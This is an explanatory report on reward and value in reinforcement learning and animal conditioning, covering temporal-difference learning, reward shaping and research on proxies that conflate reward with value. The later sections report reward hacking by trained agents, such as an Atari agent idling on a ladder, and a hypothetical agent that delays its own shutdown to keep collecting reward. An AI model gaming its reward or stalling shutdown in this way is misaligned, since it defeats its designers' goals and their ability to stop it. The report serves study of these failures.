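# Reward and value in reinforcement learning and animal learning

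## What reward and value mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, using a numerical score instead of examples of correct answers. Reward is the score for a single step. Value is a prediction of how much reward will follow. Psychologists who study animal learning have older names for a similar pair of ideas, and the two fields have traded theories for decades. *Reinforcement learning in the brain* (Niv, 2009) traces the modern subject to two lines of research. In one, Richard Sutton, who had majored in psychology, and his doctoral adviser, the computer scientist Andrew Barto, based algorithms on what psychologists knew about conditioning. In the other, electrical engineers working on optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time, developed similar learning rules.

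Whoever sets up the problem defines the reward, whatever they intend it to represent. The agent has to learn to estimate value, and its estimates can be wrong.

### Agent, state, action, reward

The agent is the part that learns and chooses, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each time step *t*, the agent is in a state $S_t$, the information it has about its situation (such as its position in a maze or the charge left in a battery), and it takes an action $A_t$. One step later it receives a reward $R_{t+1}$, a single number, and enters a new state $S_{t+1}$. The policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that it takes action *a* in state *s*. The reward function is part of the environment and assigns a number to each state or transition. Most of the theory assumes that the state contains everything about the past that is relevant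 to the future, so the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. A problem of this form is a Markov decision process.

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook, place reward outside the agent, even though an animal's rewards presumably arise in its own brain. They count whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, which includes a robot's motors, an animal's muscles and the machinery that computes reward. The agent may know exactly how the reward machinery works, but it cannot change it, because the reward defines the task. In an animal, then, reward means an internal signal, and a food pellet is an object that triggers the signal. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each pellet trigger a reward of 1.

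Designers choose rewards to make an agent achieve a goal. Researchers have taught robots to walk by giving reward in proportion to forward motion, and a robot that collects empty cans might get a reward of 1 for each can. This practice rests on what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, the claim that all goals amount to maximising expected cumulative reward. They also warn against rewarding intermediate steps, because a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them and still lose the game.

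### Return and value

What the agent tries to maximise is the whole stream of rewards from now on, with later ones usually counting for less. This sum is the return:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the next reward counts, and close to 1, a distant reward counts nearly as much as an immediate one. Discounting keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. For example, with γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. Niv points out that discounting also fits the preference of people and animals for earlier rewards, and that it is equivalent to assuming a constant interest rate, or a constant chance at each step that the task will end.

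Mistakes in these choices can be hard to notice. Sutton and Barto set an exercise about a maze robot that gets a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and shows no sign of improving. The return is 1 whether the robot escapes after ten steps or ten thousand, so escaping faster doesn't increase the return. Either a penalty of 1 for every step inside the maze or a discount factor below 1 would fix this.

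The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy. The value of an action *a* in state *s* is the return the agent can expect if it takes *a* in *s* and follows the policy afterwards.

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$$

$$q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ denotes an average over everything that could happen, given the policy. Changing the policy changes the values, even if the rewards stay the same. For example, being on a ledge has a lower value for an agent that moves at random than for one that walks straight. Lowercase *v* and *q* denote the true values, and capital *V* will denote the agent's current estimate.

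In this report, "value" always means expected return. The word has other meanings, some of which appear in the same books. Economists use it for what something is worth in exchange, or for how much a person would give up to have it. Moral philosophers use it for what is good or worth caring about, and people who speak of "human values" usually mean something similar. An agent that assigns a state a high value is predicting a high return from that state, and the prediction can be false in a way that a price cannot. It does not imply that the state is good for anyone.

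Since the return from one step is the next reward plus the discounted return from the step after, neighbouring values have to fit together. The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, states how:

$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s) \sum_{s',r} p(s',r|s,a)\,\bigl[r + \gamma v_\pi(s')\bigr]$$

Here $p(s',r|s,a)$ is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state $s'$ with reward *r*. The value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions the agent might take and the ways the environment might respond. For a given policy and a γ below 1, only one set of values satisfies the equation for every state.

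Sutton and Barto give a five-by-five grid where one can check this by hand. The agent moves north, south, east or west with equal probability, γ is 0.9, and trying to move off the grid gives a reward of −1. Leaving either of two special squares gives a positive reward and takes the agent to another square. All other moves give zero reward. The centre square's neighbours have values of 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7. Their average is 0.75, and 0.9 times that is 0.675, which rounds to the 0.7 printed for the centre.

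### Good at once and good in the long run

In their book's *Introduction*, Sutton and Barto define reward as what is good immediately and value as what is good in the long run. Rewards come first because without them there would be no values to estimate, and the only purpose of estimating values is to get more reward. Yet the agent should choose its actions by value. Values are harder to determine than rewards, because the agent receives rewards directly from the environment but has to estimate values, and keep re-estimating them, from everything it observes. Sutton and Barto consider a good way of estimating values the most important component of almost every algorithm in their book.

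A choice between two levers shows how reward differs from value. The left lever delivers one pellet immediately and then nothing. The right lever delivers nothing for two steps and then three pellets. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, pressing left has a value of 1 and pressing right has a value of 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 3 = 2.43. An agent that considered only the next reward would press left every time. Which lever has the higher value depends on γ. At 0.5, the value of pressing right falls to 0.75, and left is the better choice for any γ below about 0.58.

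Reward and value also differ for the special squares on the grid. Leaving the first gives a reward of 10, but the square's value is only 8.8 because the agent lands by the edge, where a random walker soon bumps into the wall. Leaving the second gives a reward of 5, and the square's value is 5.3 because the agent lands on a square with a slightly positive value. In golf, another example from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the reward carries almost no information about position, since every stroke gives −1, whether from the tee or from the green. The advantage of being on the green shows up only in the value, which is −1 on the green and −6 at the tee for a player who uses only a putter.

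Every method needs some score to rank behaviour by, but an agent can do without values. The *Introduction* mentions evolutionary methods, which try out whole policies, keep those that collect the most reward, vary them at random and repeat. These methods don't estimate the value of individual states, and they credit every move in a winning policy, including moves that never came up in play.

### Learning values in a corridor

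An agent can learn the value of a state that is several steps away from a reward. For example, a rat walks through a corridor with three sections, A, B and C, in that order, and gets one pellet on leaving C. The rat has no choices to make, so the problem is only one of prediction. If γ is 0.9, we can find the true values by working backwards from C with the Bellman equation: C is worth 1, B is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and A is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

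The rat knows none of this, so all its estimates start at 0. Temporal-difference learning, the method that Sutton and Barto developed as a model of conditioning, corrects an estimate after each step by comparing it with what the next step brings. The discrepancy is the prediction error:

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

It is the reward received, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the present state. The agent then moves its old estimate part of the way toward the new evidence:

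$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

The learning rate α sets how far. Let it be 0.5.

On the first trial, the rat goes from A to B and gets nothing. A and B both have an estimated value of 0, so the error is 0. The same happens on the step from B to C. When the rat leaves C, it gets an unexpected pellet, so the error is 1 and the estimate for C rises to 0.5.

On the second trial, the estimate for A doesn't change, because B still has a value of 0. The step from B now leads to a state worth 0.5, so the error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and B rises to 0.225, although no pellet has ever appeared there. At C the pellet is half expected, so the error is 0.5 and C rises to 0.75. A first changes on the third trial, when its error is 0.9 × 0.225, about 0.20, and half of that is added to its estimate. B's error is again 0.45, which raises B to 0.45, and C rises to 0.875.

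| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After trial 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After trial 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After trial 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| True value | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Over many trials, the estimates converge on the bottom row and the errors inside the corridor fall to zero. As Niv explains, the Bellman relation holds between neighbouring states only when the values are correct, so any mismatch signals that the values need adjusting. Computing the exact mismatch would require full knowledge of the environment's probabilities, so the rule above uses the reward and next state that actually occur. In a task with some randomness, the learning rate must therefore decrease over time for the estimates to settle.

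The agent could instead wait until each trial is over and move every estimate toward the return that followed. In this corridor, learning would be faster at first, and the estimate for A would be 0.405 after one trial. But the agent would have to remember the whole trial, whereas temporal-difference learning needs only the current step and the next one. The agent also couldn't use full returns in a task that never ends.

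*Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (Bech, Crochet and colleagues, 2023) reviews the evidence that dopamine neurons signal prediction errors. It describes the same backward movement for a cue that comes before a reward. At first the error occurs when the reward arrives. Once the cue predicts the reward, the error occurs when the cue appears.

If the pellet is removed after the rat has learned the corridor perfectly, the reward on leaving C drops to 0 immediately, but the rat's values stay high for a while. On the first run without food, only the value of C changes, from 1 to 0.5. On the second run, B falls to 0.675. A begins to fall only on the third run, to about 0.71, which is still most of its earlier value.

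### The same ideas in animal learning

Psychologists divide conditioning experiments by whether the outcome depends on the animal's behaviour. In Pavlovian conditioning it does not. For example, food follows the ticking of a metronome whatever the dog does, and in time the dog salivates at the metronome. In instrumental conditioning the outcome does depend on behaviour, as when a rat has to press a lever to get a pellet. Niv treats the first as learning to predict and the second as learning to select actions. In formal terms, the Pavlovian experiment corresponds to estimating values and the instrumental one to improving a policy. The match is rough, because salivating is also a behaviour.

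The law of effect is the oldest general statement about instrumental learning. In *Animal Intelligence*, Edward Thorndike (1911) held that when an animal makes several responses to a situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur. Discomfort weakens the connection, and greater satisfaction or discomfort produces a larger change. He defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve. Critics have called this behavioural definition circular. Thorndike also distinguished what satisfies an animal from what is good for it or its species. He noted that overeating and drunkenness are powerful satisfiers in people, and that many conditions that help a species survive do not satisfy its members.

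Thorndike's satisfaction corresponds to reward, and his connections between situations and responses amount to a policy. His law has no equivalent of value, which matters when reward is delayed. Thorndike imagined four boxes from which a cat could escape by turning a button, with the door opening after one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds. The cat would learn fastest in the first box and almost certainly never in the last. A learned value can help with some of that delay, because a response that leads to a promising state is credited when the animal reaches that state, before it gets the food.

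Prediction error has an ancestor too. The Rescorla–Wagner model, which two psychologists published in 1972, assigns each cue an associative strength and changes it only when an outcome comes as a surprise:

$$\Delta V = \eta\,\bigl(\lambda - \textstyle\sum V\bigr)$$

Here λ is the strength that the outcome can support, the sum runs over all the cues present, and η is a learning rate. This explains why an animal that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light added later, because the food is no longer surprising. Niv names two shortcomings of the model. It treats a whole trial as one event, so it ignores the order and timing of events within the trial. It also cannot explain second-order conditioning, in which a cue gains strength by predicting another cue that predicts food. The model has both shortcomings because it lacks the term $\gamma V(S_{t+1})$. If γ is 0 in the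 corridor, A and B stay at 0 however many pellets the rat collects at the end.

| Animal learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Situation, or the cues present | State |
| Response | Action |
| Connections between situations and responses | Policy |
| Internal signal that food or pain sets off | Reward |
| Associative strength of the cues present | Estimated value of the state |
| Surprise in the Rescorla–Wagner model | Prediction error |

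The terms "primary reinforcer" and "conditioned reinforcer" overlap with both reward and value. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* (2022) defines a reinforcer as an event that changes how often an animal makes a response when the event depends on that response. A primary reinforcer, such as food for a hungry animal, works without earlier pairing with another reinforcer. The review *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* (2023) identifies primary reinforcers by their effect on first exposure: a sweet taste reinforces, and pain drives escape. A conditioned reinforcer starts out neutral and comes to strengthen behaviour because it predicts a primary one. Examples are the clicker that dog trainers use and money, which Niv describes as a predictor of food, shelter and much else that people want.

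In the classic demonstration, the experimenter shows rats a visual cue followed by food, then gives them a lever that produces the cue but no food. The rats press it repeatedly. *On the origin of the reward function* (2025) argues that the pressing may only reflect what the rats learned about the cue and food in the first phase, so it is premature to conclude that the cue has become a reward in its own right. Temporal-difference learning accounts for the pressing without adding a new reward, because an error that comes entirely from predicted value can strengthen a response as well as a prediction. For example, when the rat in the corridor steps from B to C on its second trial, the reward is 0 and the error is 0.45, all of it from the predicted value of C.

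If conditioned reinforcement works through cached predictions like these, the order of training should matter. *Preconditioned cues have no value* (2017) reports that it did. In one experiment, rats learned that one neutral cue led to another, and only afterwards that the second cue led to food. They would not work for the first cue. In a further experiment, the second cue was followed by two sucrose pellets for four days before the first cue began to precede it. The first cue then reinforced lever pressing. The pairings were the same in both experiments, but in the first experiment the second cue did not yet predict anything when the first cue was paired with it, so there was no prediction error from which the first cue could gain value.

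## Mathematical results on treating value as reward

Temporal-difference learning is slow to pass credit back from a distant reward. In the three-section corridor, the estimate for A was only 0.10 after three pellets. In a task with thousands of steps and many wrong turns, an agent may act for a long time before it receives any reward, and until then it has little to learn from. Designers therefore often reward progress as well as success, a practice called reward shaping.

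A designer who rewards an agent for progress is using a guess about value as reward. Whether this does any harm depends on how the designer gives the reward.

### Rewards for progress

In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) explain why shaping speeds up learning. They define the reward horizon as the number of decisions a learner must make before it gets accurate feedback. A reward is less informative about an action when more decisions separate the two. They analyse a simple algorithm whose learning time grows exponentially with the reward horizon but does not depend on the total number of states. A few well-placed extra rewards can therefore greatly reduce the amount of experience this algorithm needs.

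Badly placed shaping rewards can produce strange behaviour. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting reward while it approached the goal and receiving no punishment while it moved away. In the passage of the original paper that Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the circles are around the starting point, although some later papers describe the bicycle as circling its goal.

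Klassen's lecture slides reduce the problem to a row of states with a goal at one end. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so stepping forward and back gives a total of 1. The agent can repeat this pair of moves forever and eventually collect more reward than it could by going to the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every step back, the pair gives −2, as it did before the bonuses.

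### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version of this repair. The designer picks any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. When the agent moves from state *s* to state $s'$, the designer adds to its reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The added reward is the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the present one. The same policies are optimal with and without the added rewards, even if the potential is a poor guess, though a poor guess may slow learning.

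The proof is mostly a matter of cancelling terms. The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$ to the return. The second step's bonus, discounted once, adds $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and the two $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ terms cancel. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out, after *T* steps only $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$ remains. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the term with $\gamma^T$ shrinks to nothing over a long run. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. For any policy, then,

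$$q'_\pi(s,a) = q_\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

where $q'_\pi$ is the action value with the bonuses included. The bonuses lower the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. Since this holds for every policy, Klassen notes, near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal.

If an episode stops after a few steps, the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ doesn't vanish, so an agent could collect more reward by finishing in a state with a high potential. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore requires a potential of zero in every terminal state.

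Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is safe, and so is adding a constant to them in a task that never ends. Apart from these changes, potential differences are the only additions that are safe in every environment. A designer who knows the environment well may be able to use another bonus safely, but without that knowledge, any other bonus could make a worse policy earn the most reward. They trace several well-known failures of shaping to bonuses of the wrong form.

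The theorem does not guarantee faster learning. In one of the original experiments, the agent had to cross a square grid from one corner to the opposite one. Each step gave a reward of −1, and a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Ng and colleagues set the potential of each square to minus the number of moves from there to the goal, divided by 0.8. This rough estimate of the square's value sped up learning. On a much harder task, teaching a humanoid robot to walk, Jeon, Heim and colleagues found only a marginal gain in speed (*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*). The main benefit was that the size of the bonuses mattered less, which made them easier to tune.

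The guarantee also assumes that the potential stays fixed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews twelve families of methods, many of which revise the extra rewards during training as the agent's estimates improve or new feedback arrives. Researchers do not yet know how quickly a designer can revise these rewards without destabilising the learner.

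### Differences in value and levels of value

The ideal potential is the value function itself. If Φ(*s*) equals the value of *s* under the best policy, $v_*(s)$, the reward for each step becomes

$$R + \gamma v_*(s') - v_*(s)$$

which is the prediction error, with true values in place of estimates. The best action in each state now has an expected reward of 0 and every worse action has a negative one. An agent that looked only one step ahead would choose correctly, because all the information about the future is in the next reward.

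In the corridor, the values of A, B and C are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Suppose the rat is standing in C and can turn round. It can walk out and get the pellet, or pace between C and B forever. The designer could add value to its reward in two ways. One is to add the difference, $\gamma v_*(s') - v_*(s)$, when the rat moves from $s$ to $s'$. The other is to add the full value of the section it enters, $v_*(s')$.

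| Return from C, with γ = 0.9 | Walk out | Pace for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Pellet only | 1 | 0 |
| Pellet plus differences in value | 0 | −1 |
| Pellet plus levels of value | 1 | 9.47 |

Adding differences in value to the reward lowers both returns by 1, the value of C, so walking out still has the higher return. Adding the values themselves makes the return from pacing more than nine times the return from getting the pellet. B and C have high values only because they lead to food, but a rat that receives those values as reward no longer needs the food to get a high return.

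Instead of changing the reward function, a designer can put the guess into the agent's initial value estimates. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that this is equivalent to potential-based shaping. A learner that receives the bonuses makes the same updates throughout learning as one that receives no bonuses but starts with the potential as its value estimates. This helps to explain why even a bad potential does no lasting harm. The agent corrects wrong value estimates through experience, but it never corrects a wrong reward because it treats reward as given.

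### Three states where a little value is too much

Designers can unintentionally reward an agent for levels of value, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a little of this can do damage. The paper distinguishes terminal goals, which a person wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which a person wants as a means to something else. For example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she would rather have ice cream but chose vegetables for her health, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream. An assistant that always assumes she wants vegetables for their own sake would, in the second case, mistake a means for an end.

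The mathematical version has no discounting. Marklund and colleagues judge a policy by its average reward per step over an unlimited run. An undiscounted sum of rewards could grow without limit, so they define value relative to the best achievable average, $r_*$:

$$V_*(s) = \lim_{\gamma \to 1} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_*}\bigl[(r(S_0) - r_*) + \gamma\,(r(S_1) - r_*) + \gamma^2\,(r(S_2) - r_*) + \cdots \mid S_0 = s\bigr]$$

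This is the extra reward, over and above the average rate, that an agent with the best policy $\pi_*$ can expect if it starts in *s*. Let *r* be the true reward function, which expresses the person's terminal goals, and let $\hat r$ be the proxy that the agent maximises. The proxy conflates reward and value if

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some positive *c*, some constant *k* and some β above 0 and no greater than 1. The number β is the degree of conflation. At 1, the proxy consists entirely of value, and at 0.05 it is 95% reward and 5% value. The constants *c* and *k* are there because rescaling a reward function, or adding the same amount in every state, doesn't change which policies have the highest average. The definition also requires that $V_*$ is not just a rescaled copy of *r*, since mixing the two would then make no difference.

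The example has three states and two actions.

| State | True reward | Move | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Reaches the instrumental goal with probability ε, otherwise no change | No change |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Reaches the terminal goal | No change |
| Terminal goal | *M* | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

The best policy is to move whenever possible. With *M* = 20 and ε = 1/100, the agent then spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal before starting again. Each cycle of 102 steps earns a reward of 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. Moving to the instrumental goal and staying there averages −1 per step. Marklund and colleagues call that outcome severe misalignment because no policy in this environment can do worse.

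Now suppose the proxy reward is 1 at the instrumental goal instead of −1, and equals the true reward everywhere else. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal averages 1 in proxy reward per step. An agent that keeps cycling collects 21 every 102 steps, an average of about 0.21. Staying gives nearly five times as much proxy reward, but it is the worst possible policy under the true reward. Staying has the higher average proxy reward whenever the proxy reward at the instrumental goal is more than 20/101, or about 0.198. The reward at the terminal goal is about a hundred times that, but after each visit the agent has to wait a long time in the common state again.

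How much weight on value would produce such a proxy? If we count the value of the common state as 0, the value of the instrumental goal is 18.63. From there, the agent loses 1, gains 20 and is back in the common state after two steps, in which it would have earned 0.37 at the average rate. The same reasoning gives 20 − 0.19 = 19.81 for the terminal goal. With weight β on value, the proxy reward at the instrumental goal is

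$$\hat r(\text{instrumental}) = -(1-\beta) + 18.63\beta = -1 + 19.63\beta$$

The proxy reward at the terminal goal hardly changes, since reward and value are nearly equal there. Staying therefore becomes the better choice once −1 + 19.63β exceeds 0.198, which happens when β, the weight on value, passes 0.061.

| Weight on value | Proxy reward at instrumental goal | Proxy average if cycling | True average of the policy the proxy favours |
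|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| 5% | −0.02 | 0.196 | 0.186 |
| 6% | 0.18 | 0.198 | 0.186 |
| 7% | 0.37 | 0.200 | −1 |
| 100% | 18.63 | 0.377 | −1 |

At weights up to 6%, the policy that scores highest on the proxy is also the best one. Just above 6%, the top-scoring policy is abruptly the worst one. A designer who tested the agent at a weight of 5% would find nothing wrong.

For large *M* and small ε, the tipping point is at a weight of roughly 1/*M* + ε. About 1/*M* is enough to cancel the penalty for being at the instrumental goal, and a further ε makes staying there better than cycling. With *M* at 1,000 and ε at 1/1,000, a weight of 0.2% is enough. Theorem 1 of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* generalises this result. For any minimum degree of conflation above zero, if *M* is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the proxy has a true average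 of −1. The proof uses stricter conditions than necessary. For a weight of 10%, it requires *M* above 900, although 20 is more than enough when ε is 1/100.

Marklund and colleagues also explain the result geometrically. For each policy, we can plot the proportions of time the agent spends in the three states as a point in a triangle, with the terminal goal at the top. The agent can spend at most one step in 102 at the terminal goal, so all the points it can reach lie in a thin sliver along the base. We can draw the reward function as an arrow, and the best policy is the point in the sliver farthest in the arrow's direction. The true reward's arrow points almost straight up because *M* is so large. But the sliver is so flat that tilting the arrow slightly towards the instrumental goal moves the farthest point from the top of the sliver to its bottom corner.

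Giving the agent differences in value as a bonus would not have caused this problem. The agent would gain 18.63 on reaching the instrumental goal and 1.19 on reaching the terminal goal, then lose 19.81 on returning to the common state. These sum to zero, apart from rounding. If the agent stayed at the instrumental goal, it would receive no bonus and would still lose 1 in true reward per step.

The example is fragile because the state with the high reward is hard to revisit and the agent can stay as long as it likes in a state with high value and low reward. If ε is 1/2 instead of 1/100, the agent waits only two steps on average in the common state, and the proxy's weight on value can reach 63% before staying becomes the better policy.

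### How reward models absorb value

A designer can conflate reward and value by hand, as Randløv and Alstrøm did. Marklund and colleagues are more concerned with reward functions that a program learns from people's choices, a common method in the training of language models. In the standard version, a person sees two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. The program then fits a reward function on the assumption that the person added up the rewards in each clip:

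$$P(\text{prefer } h \text{ to } h') = \sigma\Bigl(\textstyle\sum_h r - \sum_{h'} r\Bigr)$$

Here *h* and $h'$ are the clips, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88.

People consider later consequences when they choose. Someone choosing between two cars thinks about how well each will age, and someone reading a menu may think about their health. In a model from an earlier paper by Marklund and Van Roy, a person judges a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state in which it ends. If people choose this way but the program assumes that they only add up rewards, the learned reward will include the value of the final state.

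Theorem 2 covers the extreme case, in which each clip is a single step and both clips start from the same state. The reward for the shared starting state cancels out, so the person's choice depends only on the values of the two end states, but the program attributes the whole preference to those states' rewards. With unlimited data, and enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward function equals the value function plus a constant, which is conflation of degree 1.

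In the three-state example, a person might compare a clip that goes from the common state to the instrumental goal with one that remains in the common state. They know what comes next, so they strongly prefer the clip that reaches the instrumental goal. The program therefore assigns the instrumental goal a reward 18.63 higher per step than the common state's, although its true reward is 1 lower. It follows (Theorem 3) that an agent that maximises this learned reward has a true average reward of −1 whenever *M* exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). With ε at 1/100, that threshold is about 1.01. The terminal goal is worth pursuing only if *M* is above 1, so the method fails in almost every version of the example where that goal is worth pursuing.

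These theorems assume that the person anticipates values exactly, so the failure doesn't come from human error, and better-informed people would not fix it. Longer clips should help somewhat, because more of the reward that a person anticipates would occur within the clip. Marklund and colleagues expect that the program would then learn a mixture of reward and value and still be severely misaligned, but they don't prove a theorem for that case.

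The best-known example from practice dates from 2018, when Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games with reward functions learned from human preferences and demonstrations. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder to get a key, but one of their agents climbed to the top rung and stayed there. An agent can finish the level only once but can stay at the top of a ladder for any number of steps, so the game has both features that made the three-state example fragile. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), the conference version of the conflation paper, reports that in a video of that agent, the learned reward is high as the agent moves up the ladder. This fits the theory well, though it doesn't rule out some other error in the reward model. In another game, *Private Eye*, the agent collected learned reward by moving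 left and right beneath a window where a suspect was hiding. Sometimes it jumped at the suspect and missed, which Marklund and colleagues attributed to a separate fault, a reward for nearly catching the suspect.

They also offer two hypothetical cases. In the first, an AI therapist treats people with obsessive compulsive disorder, using a reward function learned from professionals' transcripts. Good therapists start by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute or so, then gradually increase the time. If the learned reward function rewards these first short abstentions, and a cured patient stops coming, the AI maximizes its reward by producing short abstentions forever. In the second, a user wants an agent to shut down. Steps towards shutdown have value, so a proxy that conflates reward with value rewards them, and the agent gets more reward by taking such steps indefinitely than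 by shutting down. A provider could patch either fault after noticing it, but another instrumental goal might then cause the same problem.

### Advantage mistaken for reward

People may also judge how good an action is compared with the alternatives, instead of how good the resulting state is. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Mark Ho and colleagues, who found that people training an agent often gave feedback of this kind. The technical term for such a comparison is the advantage:

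$$A_*(s,a) = q_*(s,a) - v_*(s)$$

The advantage is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any other. In 2024 Bradley Knox and colleagues studied what happens when a program learns the advantage from people's preferences and an agent then uses it as reward. According to Marklund and colleagues, they noted that the exact advantage preserves the optimal policies. This follows from the shaping theorem, which implies that adding differences in value to the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. With value as the potential, the shaped reward is $R + \gamma v_*(s') - v_*(s)$, and its expectation for a given action is the advantage.

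But learned reward functions are approximate, and Knox and colleagues found that agents trained on an approximate advantage did poorly in a set of episodic tasks. The corridor shows one possible reason. Walking out from C has an advantage of 0, as does the step from B to C, while turning back from C to B has an advantage of −0.19. If the learned advantage of turning back is 0.2 too high, it becomes +0.01, so the rat receives a reward of 0.01 for every lap between B and C and nothing for walking out. Because the true advantages along the best path are all 0, a small error that makes the total reward for a loop positive is enough to make pacing more rewarding than leaving.

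### How far the theorems reach

Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 1 applies only to the three-state example, and they leave a general theorem about environments with the same two features to future work. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real cases, because a learned reward function is unlikely to be an exact weighted average of reward and value, even if anticipated reward influences it heavily.

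The strict definition matters little in the example, because staying at the instrumental goal is optimal for any proxy that gives enough reward there, whatever the source of the error. With *M* = 20, ε = 1/100 and correct rewards in the other two states, any reward above 0.198 is enough. The limit to a single environment is more serious. The size of the failure depends on how rarely the agent can reach the terminal goal and how freely it can stay in states on the way, and the theorems don't show how common such conditions are in the tasks that people give to AI systems.

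In a later paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask a broader question about any proxy that scores outcomes, which is how much information about the true reward it must contain to be safe when a very capable agent pursues it. They prove a lower bound in bits, which rises as any particular outcome becomes harder to bring about. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they think the proxy could need millions or billions of terabytes. The main theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about another. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups.

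Under these conditions, an agent that acts at random is safe, and the danger comes from maximising the proxy well. This is also true in the three-state example. An agent that tossed a coin to decide whether to move or stay would complete a cycle in 203 steps on average, with a total true reward of 18, or about 0.09 per step. That is half of what the best policy earns, and far better than the −1 earned by an agent that maximises the faulty proxy perfectly.

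## Simulated agents whose rewards are selected for fitness

The reward functions discussed so far came from designers or from programs that learned them from people's choices. An animal's reward function has no designer, and reinforcement learning theory cannot explain where it comes from, because the theory works the same way for any bounded reward function. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) suggested that it comes from evolution, since animals whose rewards lead them to learn useful behaviour should leave more offspring, which inherit the same reward system. To explore this idea, the researchers tested thousands of reward functions on simulated agents and compared the agents' fitness, a score for a whole lifetime of behaviour.

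### The critic inside the body

Sutton and Barto treat whatever computes reward as part of the environment, even when it is inside an animal's body. The standard diagram of reinforcement learning obscures this by showing only one environment. Singh and colleagues divide the environment in two. The external environment contains things like food and water. The internal environment is everything in the body outside the learning system, including the critic, which computes reward (the dopamine system, for example).

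The equations stay the same, but what evolution can change becomes clearer. Evolution can change how strongly the critic responds to a pellet, or to anything else the body can detect, but not what the pellet is made of.

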